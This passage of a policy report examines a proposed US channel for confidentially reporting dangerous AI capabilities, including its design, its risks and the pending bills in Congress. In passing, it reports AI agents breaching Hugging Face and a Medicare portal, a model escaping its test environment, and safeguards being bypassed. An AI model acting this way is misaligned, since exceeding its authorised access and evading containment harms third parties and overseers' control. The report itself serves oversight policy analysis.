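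FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool by Longpre and colleagues, reduces the risk of theft by not storing reports centrally. People reporting a problem can download their report or choose who receives it. If a channel for dangerous capabilities worked this way, nobody would see all the reports, so three teams might discover the same danger without anyone noticing. A coordinator would probably have to keep records and protect them well. It should also accept anonymous reports, which only 3 of the 12 systems surveyed by Longpre and colleagues did.

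#### Protection from liability

Independent researchers can break the law by confirming a finding. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets may have received information that is illegal to possess, and testing whether a model's recipe for an illegal drug works requires making the drug. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research offers researchers limited protection because, as TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* points out, it is internal guidance and gives them no enforceable rights.

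Companies worry about regulators, leaks and antitrust claims. O'Brien's team suggested contracts in which agencies promise to use a report only for agreed purposes, along with a narrow antitrust exemption for companies that share safety information. Such promises could reasonably follow the model of the aviation waiver, protecting prompt and honest reports but not crimes or cover-ups.

A waiver of fines would not prevent another restriction like the one Commerce placed on Anthropic in June. The government can hardly promise never to restrict a dangerous model, but it could promise that, except in an emergency, it will check the report and hear from the developer first.

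#### Warning defenders without spreading the danger

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests labelling each report by model and type of harm, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about its Llama models and an agency to reports about cybersecurity. FLARE-AI already sends a single report to several recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one recipient was VINCE, a platform CISA has since replaced, where specialists could review the report and contact other affected companies.

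Automatic distribution is better suited to ordinary flaws than to biological capabilities. For the most sensitive findings, the coordinator could give each recipient only what it needed. The developer would get the full evidence, its competitors would get enough to test their own models, and a DNA supplier would get a description of the orders to watch for. This would limit leaks, but staff would have to spend more time writing several versions of each warning.

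#### Deadlines

TechInformed reports that security agencies recommend acknowledging a flaw report within a set period, such as two or three business days. Cybersecurity law offers some precedents for reporting deadlines for developers. A 2022 law set a 72-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and federal agencies have had as little as an hour.

Deadlines for reporting capabilities are harder to set, because a test result may take weeks to interpret. If the deadline were counted only from when a developer was sure of the result, the developer could delay a report by running more tests. A short early notice followed by a full report would reduce that temptation but cause more false alarms. O'Brien's team wanted deadlines but did not specify any.

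#### When no fix exists

CERT/CC normally keeps to the same 45-day disclosure limit as CISA, even if there is no patch. It makes exceptions, for example when a repair requires changes to a technical standard. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that researchers who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it themselves to force the company to act.

Someone who finds a dangerous capability could feel the same frustration, but publishing it might help attackers for years. A channel could instead set a deadline for deciding whether to publish. If officials wanted to keep the finding private for longer, they would have to tell the finder why and set a new deadline. They could also publish a warning that left out the method, although attackers would still learn where to look.

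A model with public weights is a harder case because all the remedies lie outside the model. Secrecy may still allow time to put them in place, but it becomes less useful as more people try the model.

### The university team's finding, day by day

No office today has to act on the three university researchers' finding that a popular model gave beginners dangerous biological help. The example below shows how a dedicated channel might handle it if the developer cooperates and the model's weights are not public. The timings and results are illustrative.

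- **Day 0:** The team fills out the coordinator's form. It names the model and version, describes the type of task in general terms and says how much better the volunteers with the model did. It also says that the team has not published anything. The detailed records stay on the university's own secure system.
- **Day 1:** The coordinator acknowledges the report, explains the team's legal protection and arranges a secure way to see the records.
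- **Days 2 to 5:** Two analysts, one of them a biologist, review the study. They ask whether the volunteers with only a search engine had a fair chance, and whether the model helped with a step that really holds beginners back. Planning a task is not the same as carrying it out, so they rank the report as serious but not an emergency.
- **Day 6:** The coordinator sends the full evidence to the developer and to CAISI, and a summary to the biological working group, led by the health department.
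- **Day 14:** CAISI gets similar help from the model. The coordinator asks other developers to test theirs, without giving them the volunteers' questions, and one finds the same problem.
- **Day 16:** The working group tells DNA suppliers which kinds of orders need a closer look. The notice doesn't mention the model.
- **Day 30:** Both developers have tightened their safeguards. The university team repeats part of its study and finds that the models now give much less help, though still some.
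- **Day 45:** The working group decides against publication for now, gives the team its reasons and sets another review.
- **Day 90:** The suppliers have improved their screening. The coordinator and the team agree on a public summary that describes the result and the response in general terms, without the task or the questions.

The developer would learn about the problem within a week, and DNA suppliers would get a warning they probably would not get today. The two-month wait between the developers' changes and the public summary would be harder on the researchers, who might worry that another team would publish first. Promising to credit them in the summary, as CERT/CC credits people who report software flaws, would help.

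If CAISI could not reproduce the result, the coordinator would have to tell everyone it had warned, or they might keep defending against a danger that wasn't there. If the developer refused to change its model, a coordinator without legal powers could still warn suppliers and other developers, but the public could continue using the model.

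## Should there be such a channel at all?

There should probably be such a channel, and the case for it is strongest for biological dangers, which have neither an established reporting route nor a quick fix. Any confidential channel would be a target for thieves, would struggle to check every report and would keep some facts from the public. Most of the other objections apply only to a channel that is badly designed or put in the wrong place. The weakest objection is that government testing makes reports unnecessary.

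### The argument for a channel

The case rests on four premises.

1. Defenders need time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely known or available.
2. Developers often know about the capability first.
3. No existing route takes the finding to the people who must prepare.
4. Informal contact between companies and officials fails when it matters.

If all four are true, defenders will learn of some dangers too late unless someone sets up a formal channel in advance. O'Brien's team at IAPS made much of this case in 2024. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) updates it after the events of June. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. She wants a government center where AI companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information about threats.

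The evidence for the first premise is good. In April 2026 alone, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. In mid-May a Microsoft manager told colleagues that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. A hospital or a small town would need longer to catch up than Microsoft, which is one of the richest software makers in the world and had the model before the public did.

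On the second, IAPS's *Scaling Securely* notes that frontier AI companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. Employees may also see those models with fewer restrictions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". But outsiders sometimes discover problems first. Amazon discovered the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. A channel would therefore have to accept reports from outsiders too.

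The third premise holds best for biology. Hersman points out that cyber defenders already have organisations for sharing information, while government and industry have no established arrangement for biological risks. The bills states are considering would also do little for outside researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that all ten bills regulate developers and none offers a safe harbour for security research done with AI.

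The fourth premise is only partly true. Hersman calls the June dispute over Fable 5 a "pickup game", in which officials and Anthropic made up the rules as they went along, without an agreed set of facts. But informal contact apparently worked quickly when OpenAI briefed the administration about Hugging Face. It seems to work for companies that know whom to call, as long as nobody disputes the facts. A university researcher usually has no such contacts. O'Brien's team warns that people without a trusted way to report a finding may publish it too early and alert attackers, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

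The argument also assumes that the people who receive a report can do something useful with it. That is least likely when a model might escape control, because the developer may be the only one able to contain it.

### Theft and leaks

A collection of dangerous findings would interest foreign spies and criminals. The Congressional Research Service has warned about the model details that agencies will hold under Executive Order 14409. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) adds that the intended recipients might misuse what they receive. In January 2024, intruders broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments, although CISA found no evidence that they took any data. SC Media reported that when Gold Eagle opened in July 2026, the administration had not explained how it would protect the sensitive data there.

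The best reply is to collect less and share it with fewer people. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give the government more detail than they give competitors, and tell only some agencies about the most dangerous capabilities. Hersman suggests preparing less classified versions of each warning for people who need to act on it but don't need to know everything. The full evidence could stay with the developer or university that produced it, so the channel would not need its own copy.

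This works fairly well against the theft of detailed evidence, but less well against the theft of ideas. If a model is already on sale, an attacker who reads even one line saying that it helps with a certain biological task knows where to start. No design can remove that risk completely, but the realistic alternative is a worried researcher emailing several offices, none of which has agreed to keep the message secure.

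### Too many reports, or false ones

Open-source software shows how quickly reports can overwhelm the people who check them. Popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week, but some now get hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Each report can take an unpaid maintainer two to eight hours. Many senders can't answer questions about the flaws they claim to have found.

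Some reports are false. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 published flaws from a single source and found that AI had invented 54. The fake flaws had still reached the US government's official vulnerability database. Other reports are accurate but unimportant. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects, gives the example of an "attack" that works only for someone who already has full control of the machine. The equivalent for a dangerous capability would be a report that a model can explain something already in standard textbooks.

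Better reports haven't solved the problem. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations, which stopped paying for bug reports on February 1, 2026, after a flood of fakes. The reports have since improved, but the volume is high, and Stenberg says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. He quotes an estimate from the company Contrast Security about an AI scan of one large program. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would take $128,000 of engineers' time to check at half an hour each.

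O'Brien's team based its estimate of 100 to 1,000 reports a year largely on developers testing their models about once a quarter. The estimate still looks reasonable for developers' reports, but it looks too low if the public can report too, because people can now get AI to write a convincing report in minutes. If the total reached 10,000, each of the 15 proposed staff would have to handle nearly 700 a year. Some reports would take far longer to check than a software bug, because testing a claim that a model gives dangerous help with biology might mean repeating a study with human volunteers.

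Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, says that useful reports and noise have both increased about tenfold. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Ellis argues that review queues are breaking because they were designed never to miss anything. A coordinator should probably accept that it will miss some reports. It could refuse to pay for reports, and require each one to include reproducible evidence and a comparison with what people can do without the model.

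It could also review reports from known testers first, as O'Brien's team suggested, but then an unknown researcher with a real discovery might wait for months. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes a similar problem at Apple, where a serious flaw got lost among AI-written reports. These measures should be enough for a channel that receives reports mainly from developers. A channel open to everyone would need many more staff than the 2024 plan allowed, or would have to reject many reports after a quick look.

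### Does government testing make reports unnecessary?

The administration's policy comes closest to this position, because Executive Order 14409 provides for early testing but not for capability reports. If officials could thoroughly test every powerful model, they would have less need for anyone else to report what it can do.

Testing before release can't catch every dangerous capability. The testing framework is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities. Even a compulsory test before release could come after weeks of internal use. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a paper for the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current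 testing systems. People also discover new abilities after release, sometimes by connecting a model to better tools.

More testing would reduce surprises and give a coordinator a way to check reports. It would not replace the reports, since officials may need a researcher's finding to know which test to run.

### Would companies look less hard?

Kolt and colleagues favour reporting but acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Officials can't punish a company for hiding something it never found. Commerce's restrictions on Fable 5 gave companies another reason to worry about what officials might do with a finding.

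Hersman also points out that export control laws limit who may receive information related to weapons. A company that sends a finding to the wrong person could face civil penalties or criminal charges, so it may be safer to say nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies that volunteer for the federal testing framework may also get more probing questions about their training data and model design.

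Kolt and colleagues would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system. If the system were compulsory, they would add penalties for misreporting and use independent auditors to help detect it. A law could also require certain tests, so that a company would break the law by skipping them. Developers also have their own reasons to test, since they can lose customers if an unexpected danger emerges after release.

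These measures would help only up to a point. Legal protection can shield a company from lawsuits, but it can't guarantee that officials will leave a dangerous product on the market. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a required test, but will find it harder to judge how seriously the company tried to get a bad result. The worst design would require companies to report the dangers they find without requiring them to look for any, which would give them a reason not to look. A voluntary channel mostly avoids this incentive, but it lets a company find a danger and keep quiet about it.

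### Would the government misuse the findings?

An intelligence agency that learned early about a new hacking capability might want to use it before warning anyone. The NSA already has this conflict of interest when it finds software flaws. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI is finding so many more of them. That process doesn't cover AI capabilities, so a channel for reporting them would need its own rules.

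Officials could also warn favoured companies first, or use a report as an excuse to restrict a company they dislike. This worry grew after the Fable 5 dispute. Hersman, who wants companies to share more with the government, calls the way officials applied the controls "seemingly punitive and arbitrary".

Her proposed center would have firewalls to stop agencies from using shared threat information to punish companies or prosecute people. It would stay separate from foreign intelligence collection, and companies and the government would govern it together. Shared governance might reassure large developers, but it could also let them direct warnings to themselves. Kolt and colleagues' rule for sharing among developers has a similar weakness. Only companies that contribute information would receive any, so a small developer with nothing to report might never hear that its model could have a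 dangerous ability that others had reported.

This objection is mainly about who runs the channel and under what law. The next president could revoke a firewall that exists only in an executive order, so a statute would be safer. Even then, outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, because the findings would be secret.

### What secrecy costs

Outside scientists often catch mistakes that officials miss, but most of them could not check the evidence against Fable 5. Senator Budd raised a similar concern about CAISI's unpublished assessments. If the only evidence about a model went through a confidential channel, the experts best able to challenge a bad decision might not know they had reason to.

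Kolt and colleagues would give selected experts in universities and non-profits much the same safety information as participating developers receive. That would make errors easier to catch, but the experts could not tell the public what they had learned. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the government share as much data as it can while protecting confidential details. For hacking capabilities, the secrecy need not last long after defenders have had time to patch. For biological ones, officials may never be able to publish the method safely, but they could reveal that they had received a warning and what they did about it.

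Every confidential channel has this drawback to some degree, but it is much worse than necessary when there is no deadline for reviewing secrecy. The design by O'Brien's team has no such deadline.

### First Amendment problems

A voluntary channel that asks researchers to wait before publishing raises few constitutional problems, but a law that forbids them to publish raises serious ones. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional and allow one only if the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher still call research classification a sound policy if lawmakers can get it past the courts.

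Mark and Scher expect academic research to receive strong First Amendment protection and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. In the 1990s, a federal district court treated an academic's encryption program as speech in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Mark and Scher note that the case is not binding precedent, and that courts have since considered how much a program functions as a tool and how much it expresses ideas. The closest precedent for secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear research, but few courts have ruled on restrictions of that kind. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the higher courts never settled the question.

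Compulsory reports from companies are easier to defend. Drug makers already have to tell the government about harmful side effects, and a confidential report of test results looks similar. But the government has to be careful about what it demands. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law requiring AI developers to report test scores would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one requiring them to give their opinions about controversial uses of their models.

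### The alternatives

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, makes the best case for more openness in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that keeping a software flaw secret matters much less now, because attackers can ask their own AI models to find it. Attackers and defenders are instead both short of people who can tell which flaws are real. His argument works when both sides have equally good models and the flaw has a fix. In April 2026 the public could not use Mythos Preview, so defenders did gain from hearing about flaws first. He also writes about individual software flaws, while publishing a biological capability could give attackers help for which no patch exists.

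Another approach is to let developers decide how to handle dangers and make them pay for any harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed strict liability for AI developers, under which victims would not have to prove negligence. Courts could add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a catastrophe had been possible. This would give developers a reason to fix dangers before anyone got hurt, without a new agency to read their reports. But liability alone wouldn't get a warning to a DNA supplier, and it may even discourage warnings, because a victim's lawyer could later use a written report of a danger as evidence.

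Incident reporting alone has wider support. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal requirement to report incidents after a system's public release, so that an agency can recognise national security threats and counter them quickly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that broad disclosure rules burden companies and produce little useful information. He told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that he would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. Reporting only incidents would be easier to run than a capability channel, because investigators can establish the facts of something that has already happened, but it would give defenders no warning before the first attack.

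Croxton and colleagues propose a voluntary hub, probably at NIST, that would take reports of hazards as well as incidents, including dangerous capabilities that have not hurt anyone. They estimate it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, compared with $8 million for the office that O'Brien's team designed. The hub would serve as a channel for reporting dangerous capabilities, although it would also have to handle discrimination, market crashes and many other problems.

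Gold Eagle, the cyber clearinghouse, could be the quickest place to start, since it already receives and sorts reports. Extending it makes sense for hacking capabilities, because its staff could compare a claim about a model with the flaws people are reporting, and many of the same companies would need the warning. But participation is voluntary, and the Treasury's public statements suggest an early focus on banks, according to K&L Gates. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* adds that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find.

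*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, although it could help organisations decide what to fix first. SC Media points out that Gold Eagle also joins existing federal vulnerability databases. A separate new office for hacking capabilities would add another system. Duplication is much less of a concern in biology, where Hersman argues that arrangements designed for cyber threats will not work and that no established system for sharing information exists.

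## What would the bills before Congress change?

The three leading bills would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The July version of one bill would also make large developers report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, which no federal law now requires. None of the three is known to give outside researchers an office to report to. The bills will expire if they have not passed by the time the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

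*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. The FRONTIER Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. She released a summary of a revised version on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, which carries congressional press releases. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

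The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Trahan and four other members. He has not formally joined her revision, though she says they are still talking.

The table also covers an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan and two older Senate bills. "Verifiers" are private organisations that the government would license to assess developers.

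| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | In charge | What must be reported or examined | Powers and penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In House committee | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Developers report serious incidents. Large ones also report catastrophic risk, before any harm. Verifiers refer imminent risks within 72 hours | Emergency orders. Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
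| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released | A new Commerce regulator | Verifiers assess models | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | A new Commerce regulator | Verifiers assess models | Developers need approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce, including CAISI | Developers report incidents. Government evaluators test models before internal or public use | Binding standards, power to block models, emergency orders, civil penalties and liability | Stronger state laws survive |
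| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, never introduced | CAISI | Large developers publish safety frameworks | CAISI evaluates US and foreign systems | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025 | Energy Department | Developers submit to testing and hand over information on request | No release without taking part. Fines of at least $1 million a day | No override |
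| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced May 2025 | Labor Department, for retaliation complaints | Nobody has to report anything | Reinstatement and double back pay for workers who suffer retaliation | No override |

### A duty to report before anyone is hurt

The July version of FRONTIER shows most clearly how a federal reporting duty could work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would report "critical safety incidents" to the new under secretary. Large developers would also report catastrophic risk from their models, including models they only use internally.

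H.R. 9925 defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, but its definition also covers help with cyber weapons. The bill would make the risk itself reportable, while California mainly asks developers to report incidents.

This comes closer than any current law to the capability reports that O'Brien's team proposed. The university researchers who found that a popular model gave beginners dangerous biological help would still have no federal office to report to. But if they told the model's developer and it confirmed the result, it might have to tell the under secretary, provided it was a large developer.

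"Might" is necessary because the developer would be the first to judge whether its model met the definition. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could easily argue that the volunteers could have found the same help elsewhere, or that planning a dangerous task falls far short of causing 50 deaths.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines incidents more broadly than California does. It counts unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been much harder to exclude from this definition, provided that the models were above the computing threshold. But the bill's definitions section does not explain what "loss of control" means, so a company could say that it never lost control of agents it was able to shut down.

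The computing threshold could also become outdated. The under secretary could raise it but not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

Reporting duties would also depend on a developer's size. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A small company with a dangerous model would have to report incidents, but not the dangerous capabilities that might cause them. Obernolte's Republican cosponsor, Scott Franklin, defends the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

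The reports would go to the under secretary and to any state attorney general who opted in. Congress would receive copies of emergency orders and two reports a year on their use. The summary includes no duty to warn DNA suppliers, hospitals or software makers, so the bill would send findings to the government without ensuring that they reached anyone else.

### What the government could do with a report

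Under H.R. 9925, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

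Commerce's action against Fable 5 in June included none of these steps. An order under the bill would also have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. Amazon's evidence would probably not have justified an order.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised use of other laws, which should make them less afraid to report. But officials worried about a serious but less than catastrophic danger would need another legal basis, and courts would have to decide whether the exclusivity clause allowed it.

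MONITOR, Schiff's bill, would require developers to get the regulator's approval before every release of an advanced model, so officials would not need to wait for someone to report a problem. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Critics have complained that the administration licenses models without authority from Congress, and the bill would provide that authority.

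### Private verifiers or government evaluators?

MONITOR and both versions of FRONTIER rely on private verifiers. H.R. 9925 would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a verifier. The verifier could access unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

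A verifier that depends on a few rich clients may hesitate to give them bad news. The bill tries to counter this by taking away a verifier's licence if models it assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put warnings in writing.

Verifiers would ask whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Nobody can reliably measure either the risk or the benefits, and an extremely useful model could meet this standard despite considerable risk.

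Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, argues that rules fixed in law cannot keep up with the technology. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results.

SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies instead. They would test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet standards set by the government. For dangerous capabilities, having evaluators on site may be the most important difference between the bills, because they would see a worrying test result without waiting for the company to decide that it is reportable.

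Beyond testing, the draft would allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and to require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as those OpenAI's agents took against Hugging Face.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills, but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but would lack the evaluators to tell it when to do so.

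The Hawley and Blumenthal bill also relies on government testing, run by the Energy Department. Developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request, far more than O'Brien's team wanted reports to contain. Testers would learn more about the models, but the government would have much more information to protect. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight.

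### Why Commerce, when the White House chose the NSA?

FRONTIER developed from the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft on June 4, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft took text from an older bipartisan bill that would write CAISI into law, under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Congress was therefore already working on legislation that relied on Commerce when the president turned to the NSA.

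Congress and the White House also want the agencies to do different work. The order calls for the NSA to run classified tests of cyber capabilities on models that developers volunteer. H.R. 9925 would require an office that can write rules after public comment, keep a public register, license private companies and defend its orders in open court. The bill also covers biological weapons and loss of control, which the NSA's programme does not. Trump could assign testing to an existing agency without Congress, but a regulator with power to fine companies requires a statute.

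Committee politics probably matters too. House leaders sent H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Trahan sits, and to the Science Committee. Other committees oversee the NSA, so a bill that put the NSA in charge would have gone to them, and Trahan's committee would have had less say.

The summary of H.R. 9925 includes no requirement that the NSA share its classified results with the under secretary. Unless the two agencies arranged to share them, Commerce could decide whether to restrict a model without seeing the government's best evidence of that model's hacking skills.

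Not all members of Congress favour putting the Commerce Department in charge. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). If Congress passed several of these bills without reconciling them, a developer could face emergency orders from two departments.

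### Outside researchers and employees

The frontier bills are mainly about developers. H.R. 9925 provides for reports from developers and verifiers. The published descriptions of SAFE AI and MONITOR add government evaluators and further verifiers, but no way for the public to report. A researcher could still write to the new regulator, which, unlike CAISI, would have the power to act on what it learned. But the researcher would have no assurance of a reply and no protection from being sued by the developer.

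Congress could do more for employees than the July version of FRONTIER would. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the bill's audits and mandatory safety frameworks, but objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections, which were useful, but Obernolte and Trahan dropped them when they turned that draft of nearly 300 pages into a narrower bill.

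The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced, would fill this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category would cover a tester who reported that her managers had told her to drop a worrying biological result, even if the company had broken no law.

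She could report to a federal regulator, the Justice Department, a member of Congress or her own managers. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not ruled within 180 days, sue in federal court. A contract could not make her give up these rights. California's law protects only employees whose jobs involve the most serious risks, so this bill would considerably improve protection for most AI workers. It would not require anyone who received her report to investigate it.

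### State law and the wider objections

The most contentious question has been whether federal law should override state law. The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

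Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override of state law in July. H.R. 9925 would let states regulate how people use AI, but not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary says the clause targets laws such as California's and New York's. The sponsors wanted one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. That is a reasonable aim, since companies would otherwise report the same event to several governments on different deadlines. But California's office accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. If the override displaced that system, outsiders would lose their only official route for AI reports, and H.R. 9925 would not replace it.

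The three newest proposals all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Jacobs describes SAFE AI as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. But Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

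The sponsors base much of their case on the summer's incidents. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of H.R. 9925's sponsors cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

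Advocacy groups want more than FRONTIER offers. A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen demanded binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations and no override of stronger state laws in a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026). The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, while SAFE AI appears to meet all three demands.

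A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that *Politico* published in October, is the clearest public sign of what a developer would prefer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic had called in June for a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, so the company and its critics agree that Congress should write one but disagree about how easily the government should be able to use it.

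SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, and Beyer says its authors are still asking experts and congressional committees for advice on the text. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE AI group when they reintroduce their bills. The bills would still need the signature of a president whose executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

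## Who should operate the channel?

No existing agency could run the channel well by itself. Finders would trust an office that can't punish them, but such an office also couldn't make a company hand over missing facts or fix a model. The best arrangement is probably a single intake office outside the intelligence and enforcement agencies. CAISI would check the evidence, and agencies such as CISA and the health department would warn the people who must respond. So far, the administration's Super Intelligence Force has instead asked a Defense Department official, Emil Michael, to build a reporting system for AI companies.

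The choice matters because companies don't always know whom to tell. According to Fischer and Presta, when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. A researcher reporting a biological finding to the US government today would have to use something like that inbox.

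### Six tests for an operator

1. Finders trust it not to use a report against them.
2. Its staff can judge technical evidence, in biology as well as computing.
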